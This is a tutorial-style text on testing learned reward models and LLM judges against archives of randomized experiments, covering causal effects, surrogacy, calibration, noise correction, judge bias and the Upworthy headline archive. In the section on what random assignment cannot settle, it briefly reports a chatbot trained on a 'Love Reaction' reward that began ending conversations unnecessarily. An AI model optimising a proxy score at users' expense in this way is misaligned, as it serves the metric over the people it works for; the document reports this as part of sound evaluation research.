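# Using public archives of randomized experiments to test learned reward models

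## What does it mean for a reward model to recover a causal effect?

A reward signal is a learned score that estimates how good people will find an output, or how they will respond to it. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a headline, an advertisement or a recommended video. Developers use such scores to train language models and to choose among candidate outputs, often without asking anyone about the particular output. They are making a causal assumption that people who get the higher-scoring version respond better than they would have to the other one. Randomized experiments can check this assumption for the versions they compare, and some organisations have published records of their experiments.

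### Reward signals

A reward model is a model trained on human choices, ratings or behaviour to give an output a score. In language-model training the usual raw material is pairwise choices. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the procedure, raters see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The reward model then learns a score r for each answer through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

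P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula by assuming that every item has a hidden strength, exp(r), which people's choices reflect with some noise. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers.

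The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change any predictions, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first user got the better answer. The formula also puts all answers on one scale. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that people's choices sometimes run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce.

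Other reward models learn from behaviour. A news site's log records how often it showed each headline and how often readers clicked, and a model trained on the log can predict the click rate of a new headline. Publishers can use such a model to pick a headline before anyone has seen it. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice in marketing, where firms predict which customers are likely to leave and send them a discount.

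An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs, with no training on the outcome in question. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot because judges are cheap and fast. Frauen and colleagues list known biases: the order of the answers affects the verdict, and judges overrate long answers and answers from their own model. Collecting more verdicts makes the estimate more precise, but these biases remain, so it is still an estimate of the wrong quantity.

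### Potential outcomes and average effects

Statisticians define an effect by means of potential outcomes. Suppose a site considers a new headline in place of an old one; that change is the intervention. For each reader, Y(1) is the outcome if the reader sees the new headline and Y(0) the outcome if the reader sees the old one. The effect on that reader is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because a reader on a given occasion sees one headline or the other. An experiment can, however, estimate the average:

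average treatment effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0), over the whole population

The effect for a subgroup, such as readers on phones, is the same difference of means within that subgroup. Averaging the subgroup effects, weighted by subgroup size, gives the overall effect.

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states two assumptions behind this notation. The first is no interference, meaning that one person's outcome must not depend on which version other people got. The second is that each version must have a definite meaning. The first may not hold when readers pass a story on to friends. The instruction "Rewrite it as a question" is too vague to satisfy the second, since an editor could follow it in many ways, with different effects.

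Under random assignment, chance alone decides who gets which version. The groups then have no other systematic differences, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. Random assignment removes confounding, in which a common cause influences both which output people saw and what they did, making the correlation differ from the effect. The textbook simulates 500 patients whose average treatment effect is close to −0.5. A doctor who assigns treatment by coin flip finds a difference of −0.55, but one who knows how each patient will respond, and treats only those the treatment will not harm, finds +2.17.

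*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies the distinction to text. A text's average rating from the people who happened to read it can differ from the average it would get if everyone read it. In the paper's example, the people most likely to read hate speech are also the most likely to rate it well, so a model trained on those ratings will overestimate its appeal to people in general.

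### An invented example

In a made-up example, a site publishes 200 stories, 100 on popular subjects and 100 on ordinary ones, and shows each to the same number of readers. The editor likes to put question headlines on strong material, so 80 of the popular stories have one, but only 20 of the ordinary stories do. The rest have plain statements as headlines. Any given story would get fewer clicks with a question headline than with a plain statement.

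| Click rate | Question headline | Plain statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular story | 4.4% | 5.0% | −0.6 points |
| Ordinary story | 1.2% | 1.4% | −0.2 points |
| Editor's log | 3.76% | 2.12% | +1.64 points |
| Randomized test of all stories | 2.8% | 3.2% | −0.4 points |

In the editor's log, the average click rate is (80 × 4.4 + 20 × 1.2) / 100 = 3.76% for question headlines and (20 × 5.0 + 80 × 1.4) / 100 = 2.12% for statements. A click model that cannot distinguish popular subjects from ordinary ones learns that a question adds 1.64 points. Suppose the site instead writes both headlines for every story and flips a coin to decide which one each reader sees. Questions then average (4.4 + 1.2) / 2 = 2.8% and statements (5.0 + 1.4) / 2 = 3.2%, so the average treatment effect is −0.4 points. The model's reward effect, the difference in mean reward score between the two versions,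 has the wrong sign. A longer log from the same editor would not fix this. A model that could recognise popular subjects from the wording would do better, to the extent that the wording reveals what the editor knew.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* reports a reversal of this kind among 700 kidney-stone patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases overall and a small puncture in 83%, but surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Large stones are harder to treat, and doctors had used surgery on 77% of them but only 24% of the small ones. Stone size was recorded, so the treatments could be compared among patients with similar stones. A log of headlines may well omit the variable needed for such a comparison.

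Real headline tests also show a penalty on questions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reports that in 417 randomized tests of a question against a non-question, the question lowered the click rate by an average of 0.116 percentage points. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.174 between having a question mark and winning, in headline pairs from the same public collection of tests. When asked which headline it would click, a language model with 8 billion parameters picked the question more often. After the model was trained on the results of earlier tests, the correlation between having a question mark and being picked was −0.165, close to the readers' own. The untrained model's preference for questions did not come from an editor's log for this site, so confounding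 is only one way a signal can get the sign of an effect wrong.

Jung and An also show how a click model can keep an article's popularity out of the headline's score. In one of their training methods, the predicted click rate depends on the sum of two terms, one for the article's appeal and one for the headline. All headlines in a test share the article term, so only the headline term can account for differences in their click rates. This works because each article ran under several headlines. In the invented log, each article had only one headline, so an article term could account for every difference in clicks, and the model would have no data from which to learn the value of a question.

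### Level, rank and size

Saying that a reward model "predicts how people respond" can mean that it predicts the level of an outcome, ranks versions correctly, or gives the size of an effect. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

The click model in the invented example predicts the level of clicks fairly well. The editor's next hundred question headlines will average a click rate of about 3.76%, as the model predicts. But that prediction holds only while the editor reserves questions for popular stories, so it becomes unreliable when somebody uses the model to choose headlines. If the model had learned the click rate each headline would get under random assignment, its levels would also have given the right ranking of headlines and the right size of the differences between them. Testing predictive accuracy on more of the same log cannot show which of these two kinds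 of level a model has learned.

A signal ranks two versions correctly if it gets the sign of the difference right. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, stress how much this can differ from estimating the size accurately. If the true effect is −0.4 points, a model that estimates −2.0 picks the right headline despite an error of 1.6, while a model that estimates +0.1 picks the wrong one with an error of only 0.5.

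A related task is to rank people by how much one fixed intervention would affect them, and *Rank-Learner* (2026) notes that many decisions need only this ranking. Signals with no causal training sometimes rank people well. In *The Amenability Framework* (2025), a model that only predicted who would convert (take the action the firm wanted) estimated effect sizes poorly but ranked people by effect better than a model trained to estimate the effects. This happened because its errors increased with the true effect, which widened the gaps between people in the correct order. In the invented example, the editor's habit created a bias that worked against the correct order. Whether a confounded signal ranks well therefore depends on how its bias varies with the true effect, which is hard to know without an experiment.

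The size of an effect matters when a decision involves a trade-off. A discount that keeps a customer is worth sending only if the gain exceeds its cost. Reinforcement learning also depends on size, because it can trade a small loss in score on some answers for a large gain on others. A signal may have the right sign but be too small. Persson and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict click rates for the headlines in their 417 tests and averaged ten answers for each. In these predictions, using a question in a headline lowered the click rate by 0.045 points, about 39% of the true drop.

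If the ranking is sound, experimental data can correct the size of the predicted effects. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe one method for scores attached to people. It sorts the people into bins by score, measures the effect within each bin from an experiment, and fits a straight line from score to effect. This keeps the order and puts the scores in the same unit as the effect. A Bradley-Terry score needs a conversion of this kind before anyone can compare it with clicks or votes, because it is measured in log-odds of winning a comparison.

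In the strict sense, a reward model recovers a causal effect if its reward effect matches the average treatment effect when both are in the same unit. In a weaker sense, it recovers the effect if the two agree in sign. The two senses require different formulas for scoring a signal. Researchers also use "causal" for a different property of reward models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, changes the final answer of a mathematical solution from right to wrong and checks that the score falls. This is a useful test of what the score depends on, but it doesn't measure how people respond.

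### What random assignment can and cannot settle

A sound randomized experiment establishes, up to sampling error, the average effect of what the experimenters assigned on what they measured, among the people who took part. Persson and colleagues write that an experiment on people is correct by design, whereas one that uses a language model's answers to simulate readers is correct "only by assumption".

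The 417 headline tests randomly assigned whole headlines to readers. The versions differed in other words besides the question mark, so Persson and colleagues interpret their estimate as the effect of a question headline as a whole. It does not measure the effect of adding a question mark to an otherwise unchanged sentence.

Random assignment also cannot show that the measured outcome is worth pursuing. Jung and An remark that readers may dislike click-bait and still click it. A flawless experiment on clicks will therefore favour the click-bait. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's user would leave a "Love Reaction" on a message, then trained the chatbot on that score at two different weights. In a randomized test with at least a million prompts per version, Love Reactions rose with the weight on the score,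 so the reward model had correctly predicted the direction of the effect. But the version trained with the higher weight had also begun to end conversations unnecessarily. The experiment established the effect on Love Reactions, but a count of reactions could not show whether users were better off.

Delay causes a similar problem. A company may care whether people still use its product in a year, while its experiments record what they clicked this week. Persson and colleagues observe that a language model's score must then stand in for the short-term outcome, which must itself stand in for the long-term one.

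An archive here is a public dataset that records which treatments were randomly assigned, to whom or to how many people, and the outcomes. The main kinds are headline tests by news publishers, logs of recommendations and advertisements, trials in social science, policy and health, and randomized comparisons of chatbot answers.

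## How is a reward signal scored against a set of past experiments?

A single experiment tests whether a reward signal got one difference right, and sampling error leaves even that result uncertain. To estimate how often the signal will be right about the next change, an evaluator has to repeat the comparison over many experiments of the same kind.

### The procedure

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, sets out the logic for offline evals, tests that score a system on a fixed set of tasks without any users. The same steps work for any reward signal:

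1. Choose the class of interventions before looking at results, for example new headlines for an unchanged article.
2. Score both versions in each experiment.
3. Subtract the old version's mean score from the new version's to get the reward effect.
4. Estimate the average treatment effect from the recorded outcomes, with its standard error.
5. Compare the two effects across experiments that played no part in building the signal.

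For click rates, the estimate in step 4 is p₁ − p₀, the difference between the two observed rates. Its standard error is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the number of times the site showed each version. The median headline in the pairs that Persson and colleagues used was shown 3,178 times. With that many showings per headline and a click rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.25 percentage points. That is roughly twice the average penalty on question headlines, so a single test provides almost no information about an effect of that size.

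Step 5 requires keeping the training experiments separate from the test experiments. Jung and An trained on experiments from before October 2014, tested on later ones, and kept all headlines from the same experiment in the same set. They also wrote down their main comparison before running it. Schultzberg kept only one intervention per experiment, because when two new headlines are compared with the same old one, both comparisons share the old headline's sampling error.

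Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that checking whether a signal reproduces people's individual responses is a poor substitute for checking the treatment effects it predicts. Across models and prompts, the realism of simulated responses correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the estimated effects. Choosing a model or prompt for realism sometimes made the estimates less accurate. The pattern recurred in two further experiments, which spanned 12 and 27 countries and had 20,785 participants in all.

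### Measures of agreement

Pair accuracy is the share of tested pairs in which the signal gives the higher score to the version with the better observed outcome. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so a pair that differs by 0.1 points counts as much as one that differs by 3. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the evaluator includes. Jung and An took one pair per experiment, and only if the click rates differed at the 5% significance level, which kept 67% of their test experiments. Even among these pairs, a small model they had trained on clicks ranked 79.8% correctly in the third with the smallest gaps in click rate and 87.1% in the third with the largest.

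Without such a filter, noise limits how well any signal can score. If true effects and sampling errors are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, the better version has the better measured result in only 75% of experiments. A perfect signal would therefore have a pair accuracy of 75%.

The rule for ties can change the score a lot. Jung and An showed a language model with 8 billion parameters each pair in both orders, and its pick often changed with the order. Its accuracy was 33.2% if a changed pick counted as an error and 56.5% if it counted as half right. Accuracy was 62.1% on the pairs where the pick stayed the same.

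Top-1 hit rate is the share of experiments in which the highest-scoring version also had the best observed outcome. It suits tests with several versions. The rate expected from random guessing is 1 divided by the number of versions, averaged across experiments, which came to 25.1% in Jung and An's test set. Picking a close second earns no credit, and when many versions are nearly equal, which one comes first is largely luck. One of Jung and An's trained models got 86.5% of pairs right but picked the top headline in only 46.1% of tests.

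The calibration slope shows whether predicted effects have the right size. The evaluator first converts scores to the unit of the outcome, then fits

estimated effect = a + b × predicted effect + error

A slope b below 1 means the predictions are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describes this fit for subgroups of people, weighting each subgroup by the inverse variance of its experimental estimate so that precise estimates count for more. Even when the slope is 1, individual estimates can fall far from the line.

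Treatment effects estimated from a model's predictions of outcome levels are often too small. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) shows why, using predictions of wealth from satellite images. If a model shrinks its predictions towards the mean by a factor k, the estimated treatment effect is also multiplied by k. Dividing the estimated effect by k corrects this, but estimating k adds some error.

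Squared error measures how far the predicted effects are from the experimental ones. Those are noisy, so Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, subtract the sampling variance:

corrected squared error = mean of [(predicted effect − estimated effect)² − standard error²]

If the prediction is independent of the sampling error, this is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the prediction and the true effects. The estimate can be negative by chance, and it doesn't distinguish errors of sign from errors of size.

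Finally, the correlation across experiments measures how closely reward effects and estimated effects follow a straight line. Multiplying every reward effect by ten, or adding 5 to each, does not change the correlation. A signal can therefore correlate perfectly with the real effects and still predict a gain from every harmful change.

In an invented set of four experiments, the estimated effects are +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4 points, each with a standard error of 0.1.

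| Signal | Predicted effects | Pair accuracy | Calibration slope | Corrected squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −1, +1, −3 | 50% | 0.1 | 4.09 | 0.71 |
| A divided by 10 | +0.3, −0.1, +0.1, −0.3 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| B | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 100% | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Always zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | all ties | undefined | 0.09 | undefined |

Dividing signal A by ten cuts its squared error about a hundredfold and gives it an ideal slope, but the rescaled signal still picks the wrong version in half the experiments. Signal B has the same squared error and picks the right version in all of them.

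### Two baselines

Any squared error needs comparing with the error from predicting zero effect for every experiment. Shrinking predictions towards zero cuts squared error whenever they are too large, even if they contain no information. Suppose every true effect is +0.2 or −0.2 and a signal predicts +2 or −2 by coin flip. Its mean squared error is 4.04. Dividing its predictions by ten brings this down to 0.08, a fiftyfold improvement, but predicting zero gives 0.04. More generally, if an evaluator multiplies all predictions by the best possible constant, the remaining error is

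mean squared true effect × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, taken about zero and not about their means. Only r can bring the error below that of predicting zero.

Hut and Masoero prompted a language model to act as real customers of a large e-commerce service and simulated 67 past marketing tests. The simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the size of the median real effect. On 16 of the tests, a calibration step cut the squared error about 77-fold. The calibration data came from before each test, when every customer saw the control version, so it showed by how much the simulated customers clicked too often but not which marketing design worked better. Hut and Masoero don't report the error from predicting zero effect, so it is unclear whether the calibrated predictions were more accurate than that.

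The same baseline helps interpret sign overlap, their measure of direction. Sign overlap is the average of 1 − |p − q| across tests, where p is the probability of a positive effect according to the experiment and q is the probability according to the simulation. They give 0.50 as the level for random answers, and their simulation scored 0.70. But if a third of experiments had p = 95%, a third 50% and a third 5%, a signal that was always 50% would also score 0.70. Their plain sign accuracy, also 0.70, is better evidence that the simulation had some information about direction. When they converted the probabilities into three decisions (launch, harmful or inconclusive), the simulation's decisions matched the experiments' 41% of the time, against 33% by chance.

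Jung and An build the zero baseline into one of their measures. They convert each score to a click rate and measure how much more probable the observed clicks are under those rates than under a model in which all headlines in a test share one rate. A signal that reflects only the article's popularity therefore scores zero.

The second baseline is a simple text classifier trained on the outcomes of earlier experiments. Jung and An fitted one to word counts and another to sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. These got 69.4% and 74.7% of the test pairs right. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong LLM judge, got 72.1%, well above 50% but between the two classifiers. The comparison slightly favors the classifiers, which were trained on 4,928 earlier pairs from the same site. The judge's choices may still be informative, but anyone with the archive can train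 a cheaper classifier that works about as well.

A difference between two signals' scores also needs a margin of error. To estimate it, Jung and An resample whole experiments with replacement and recompute both scores each time. On a subset of 600 pairs, they could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 4 to 5 points between two trained models.

### Unit-level and trial-level surrogacy

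Medical statisticians needed stand-ins for slow outcomes long before anyone trained a reward model. A cancer trial can take years to measure survival, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that can be used in its place. A reward score is likewise a surrogate for clicks, purchases or satisfaction.

The central condition in the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 definition of a surrogate is unit-level surrogacy. It requires that, within one experiment, a person's outcome Y is independent of the assignment W given the score S, so the whole effect has to pass through the score. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to confirm this. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* adds that the condition can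 be misleading when the surrogate and the outcome share a common cause. A treatment may improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still harm patients.

For many reward signals, the condition is trivially true within one experiment. If every reader of a headline gets the same score, the score reveals which headline a reader saw, so the assignment adds no further information. The condition can fail only when scores vary among people who got the same version, or when the evaluator combines experiments.

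Trial-level surrogacy means that, across experiments, effects on the surrogate (here, the reward) predict effects on the real outcome. Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes developed a method for assessing this in 1997, and Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs developed others soon after. The analyst plots each trial's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate and fits a line through the points. As *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* explains, Daniels and Hughes require a non-zero slope and an intercept of zero, so that no effect on the surrogate implies no effect on the outcome. The method can work from summary results, so it suits archives that publish only totals for each version.

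*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case from breast cancer treatment. Patients with operable breast cancer tend to live longer if they have no detectable tumour left after drug treatment. Yet in randomized trials, the effects of new drugs on this response have not carried over to survival.

Schultzberg proves with two constructed cases that neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. In the first, every intervention raises the mean score by 1 or 2, and within each experiment a person's outcome depends only on the score, so unit-level surrogacy holds. But a higher score improves the outcome in half the experiments and worsens it in the other half. Schultzberg picks the slopes so that the effect on the outcome is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the reward effect. The reward effect therefore doesn't help predict whether an intervention improves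 or worsens the outcome.

In the second case, each experiment has one true effect, which shifts both the score and the outcome by its full amount, each with its own noise. The reward effect equals the real effect in every experiment, so trial-level surrogacy is perfect. But unit-level surrogacy fails, because a person's score is a noisy measure of the effect and the assignment still helps predict the outcome once the score is known.

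The first case requires the relation between score and outcome to change between experiments. When the relation is the same in a new setting as in the archive, comparability holds and unit-level surrogacy becomes useful.

### Calibrating scores to human outcomes

Persson and colleagues use these two conditions to show when a language model's answers can replace human outcomes. From past experiments they learn a calibration function, μ(x, s): the mean outcome among people with characteristics x for whom the model gave the score s. For a new intervention they collect only scores. Their theorem states that

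average treatment effect = mean of μ(X, S) under the new version − mean of μ(X, S) under the old version

The proof starts with the mean outcome under each version among people who share the same characteristics and score. Under random assignment, averaging these group means over the characteristics and scores seen under a version gives the overall mean outcome for that version. Unit-level surrogacy means that each group mean depends only on the characteristics and score, not on the version. Comparability means that the μ learned from past experiments also applies to the new one. The new scores must also lie in the range that the past data cover.

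The score can be on any scale, because the calibration function μ converts it. In one simulation, the true effect was 0.30. The raw scores gave 0.75, while the calibrated estimate was within 0.001 of the truth. When part of the effect bypassed the score, the estimate missed about 40% of that part. Changing μ between the past and new settings also biased the estimate, in proportion to the change.

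Past experiments allow a falsification test of surrogacy:

1. Fit μ on some of the experiments, ignoring which version each person got.
2. Predict the outcomes in the others.
3. For each version, average the observed outcomes minus the predicted ones, and divide by the standard error.

If surrogacy holds and μ fits well, both averages should be close to zero. A large deviation means the score misses part of the effect or μ has the wrong form. In the headline data, a straight-line μ failed by 3.8 standard errors, and two more flexible forms passed. Passing is weak evidence about a new intervention because it may work in ways the past ones did not.

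A language model adds a further difficulty, because it can give a different answer each time. Persson and colleagues write each answer as a stable mean plus noise. With one answer per person and a straight-line μ, the fitted slope is too flat, and the estimated effect tends to R × the true effect, where

R = variance of the stable mean / (variance of the stable mean + variance of the noise)

Here the variance of the stable mean is its variance among people with the same characteristics. Averaging K answers per person divides the noise variance by K. If the noise variance of a single answer equals the variance of the stable mean, one answer per person recovers half the effect and an average of ten recovers 91%. In a deliberately noisy simulation with a true effect of 0.30, the estimate was 0.02 with one answer per person and 0.28 with 200.

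### How noise weakens the correlation

The same arithmetic applies across experiments. Let T_S and T_Y be the variances of the true reward effects and true outcome effects across experiments, and C their covariance. The strength of trial-level surrogacy is the squared correlation

R² = C² / (T_S × T_Y)

An archive contains only estimates of these effects, with average sampling variances N_S and N_Y. If the two sampling errors are unrelated, they inflate both variances and leave the covariance alone. With enough experiments, the observed squared correlation is therefore

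C² / [(T_S + N_S)(T_Y + N_Y)] = κ_S × κ_Y × R²

where κ_S = T_S / (T_S + N_S) and κ_Y = T_Y / (T_Y + N_Y). Each κ is a reliability ratio, the share of the observed variance in estimated effects that is true variation and not sampling noise.

Schultzberg gives the example of a customer-support chatbot. The reward signal is a rating of whether replies resolve the customer's problem, and the outcome is whether the customer manages without a human agent and doesn't return within seven days. True reward effects have a variance of 4, and their estimates have a standard error of 1 point, so κ_S = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. True outcome effects have a variance of 0.09, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.3 points, so κ_Y = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed value is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. An evaluator who treated 0.24 as the true R² would conclude that the signal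 explains about a quarter of the variation in true outcome effects, when it explains 60%.

Subtracting the reported sampling variances before computing the correlation corrects for this. In the example, the observed variances are 5 and 0.18, and subtracting 1 and 0.09 recovers 4 and 0.09. The corrected variances are right on average, but the resulting R² is still imprecise in archives of realistic size. For each row below, Schultzberg simulated 1,000 archives of 200 experiments and reported the typical (root mean squared) error.

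| True R² | Noise variance ÷ true variance | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.173 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.372 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.440 | 0.284 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.601 | 0.162 |

The correction helps most when the relation is strong. With a weak relation and noisy data, it increases the typical error. An error of 0.17 around a true value of 0.5 is large enough to make a mediocre signal look good or poor. Schultzberg computed nominal 95% intervals by resampling experiments. In archives of 100 to 400 experiments, these intervals contained the true value 92 to 94% of the time.

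The correction mainly assumes that the experiments are a fair sample of the class, that the reported standard errors are right, and that the errors in the two effects are unrelated. Schultzberg violated the last two assumptions in simulations with a true R² of 0.60. Standard errors that were 20% too small lowered the average estimate to 0.34. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised it to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. An unfair sample can distort the estimate as much. If a company ran experiments only on changes that had already scored well, the subtraction may remove more variance than the data contain, and the estimate can come out as 1.

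Errors in the score and the measured outcome are usually unrelated when a model scores text alone, because the score doesn't depend on who took part in the experiment. They are related when the score and the outcome come from the same users. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied this problem using 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando and 69 short-term metrics that might substitute for a slow one, such as customer lifetime value. One solution is to estimate the effects on the short-term and slow metrics from separate random halves of the customers, so that the estimates share no sampling error.

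Provenzano also found that removing shared error can make it harder to choose the best of several signals. Suppose signal A has a true covariance with the outcome of 1.0 and signal B has 0.8, and shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed covariances are 2.0 and 1.2. An exact correction recovers the true values, which reduces the gap between the signals from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the noise from having few experiments unchanged. Telling A from B as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

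In simulations based on the Zalando archive, the uncorrected method ranked two metrics correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction. The uncorrected method did better because metrics with more shared error also tended to be better metrics. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated data, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2%, behind nearly all the corrections. Evaluators should therefore correct for shared error when measuring how good a signal is, but they may do better without correcting if they only want to pick the best signal using a small archive.

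### Mixing classes of intervention

The first step of the procedure matters because a correlation can come entirely from differences between classes. Schultzberg gives an example with two equally common classes, say small prompt changes and replacements of the whole model. Within each class, reward effects and outcome effects are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. Pooling adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, so the squared correlation is

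9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The signal can distinguish between classes of changes but is useless for choosing between two changes of the same class, which is the decision a team usually faces. Similarly, a benchmark that ranks very different chatbots correctly may still fail to rank similar ones.

In a less extreme simulation, R² was 0.72 in one class and 0.02 in the other. Pooling them gave 0.27, which is wrong for both. Schultzberg suggests fitting the line separately in each class and testing whether the slopes agree. A second check is to predict the outcome effects in held-out experiments, regress the observed effects on the predictions, and test whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Either check can miss classes that nobody has thought to separate.

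### A rule for skipping the experiment

If trial-level surrogacy is strong enough, a team can sometimes use the reward effect alone to decide whether to ship a change. Under Schultzberg's rule, the team ships the change if, given the reward effect, the probability that the real effect is zero or negative is at most a chosen limit. It drops the change if the probability that the real effect is positive is at most that limit. Otherwise, it runs a randomized test.

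To compute these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that true effects are normally distributed across the class. For a change with an observed reward effect x, the predicted real effect is

mean outcome effect + [C / (T_S + N_S)] × (x − mean reward effect)

In the support example, the mean true effect is 0.05 points, the mean reward effect is 0.5 points, and each extra point of reward predicts only 0.093 points of real improvement. True effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. To keep the risk of a non-positive effect to 10%, the predicted improvement must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points, which requires a reward effect of at least 2.94 points. The rule kills changes whose reward effect is below −3.02 points. Even with an R² of 0.6, it ships only 14% of changes and kills 6%, and the other 80% still need an experiment.

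These figures assume that the team knows the variances and the covariance exactly. Schultzberg also simulated teams that estimate them from past experiments and aim to keep the share of shipped changes with a non-positive effect below 5%. On average the share was only about 3%, but it exceeded 5% for a fifth of the teams with 100 past experiments and for 6% of those with 400. The excess was larger when a fifth of the changes came from a hidden class with a much weaker relation. In that case, 26% of shipped changes had a non-positive effect, against a limit of 10%. The estimate of R² for the mixture was nearly right, so a team could not have detected the problem from it.

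### Judges that treat the two versions differently

The corrections so far deal with random error, but an LLM judge can also make systematic errors. These do little harm only if they are the same for both versions. Suppose a judge passes or fails each reply. Its sensitivity is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies it fails. If these are 90% and 95% for both versions, the reward effect is the true change in the share of good replies multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. The sign is right, and if the factor is the same in every experiment, the correlation across experiments doesn't change.

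Suppose a change raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but the style of the new replies makes the judge miss slightly more of the good ones, so its sensitivity falls to 87%.

| | Good replies | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 0.90 × 63 = 56.70 | 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 0.87 × 65 = 56.55 | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 | 58.30% |

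The judge's scores show a loss of 0.25 points when there was a gain of 2.0. Schultzberg splits this result into 1.70 points of signal (0.85 × 2.0) minus 1.95 points of bias (0.03 × 65). As with other judge biases, collecting more verdicts doesn't help. Subtracting sampling variances doesn't help either, because the bias is not sampling noise.

The team needs human labels for replies from both versions, because checking the judge against people on the old version alone would not reveal the problem. With both sets of labels, it can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version and correct the reward effect. If it knows only that neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than 3 points between versions, the observed change of −0.25 points is compatible with any true change from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

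## What does the Upworthy archive of headline tests contain, and which tests are sound?

The headline tests in the examples so far all come from Upworthy, a US publisher founded in 2012 and known for headlines that make people curious enough to click. Upworthy ran a randomized test for every article and then chose one version for the whole site. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The records run from 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015 and cover 32,487 experiments with 150,817 versions. Upworthy's software randomly assigned a version to a visitor 538,272,878 times, and 8,182,674 of these assignments led to a click.

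### What the records show

For each article, Upworthy's editors wrote several "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt. The packages appeared as suggestions on the site's other article pages, and software randomly assigned one package to each browser session. The site ran only one experiment at a time. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) reports that every package within a test had the same position on the page.

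Each row of the archive describes one package. It lists the package's test, when the package was created, its headline, excerpt and image ID, the number of sessions assigned to it (impressions), and the number of those sessions with a click. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) includes two sample tests. The click rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Test | Headline (shortened) | Impressions | Clicks | Click rate |
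|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water… | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| 1 | How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked… | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| 1 | Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing… | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |
| 2 | If You Know Anyone Who Is Afraid Of… | 4,155 | 120 | 2.89% |
| 2 | Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother… | 4,080 | 41 | 1.00% |

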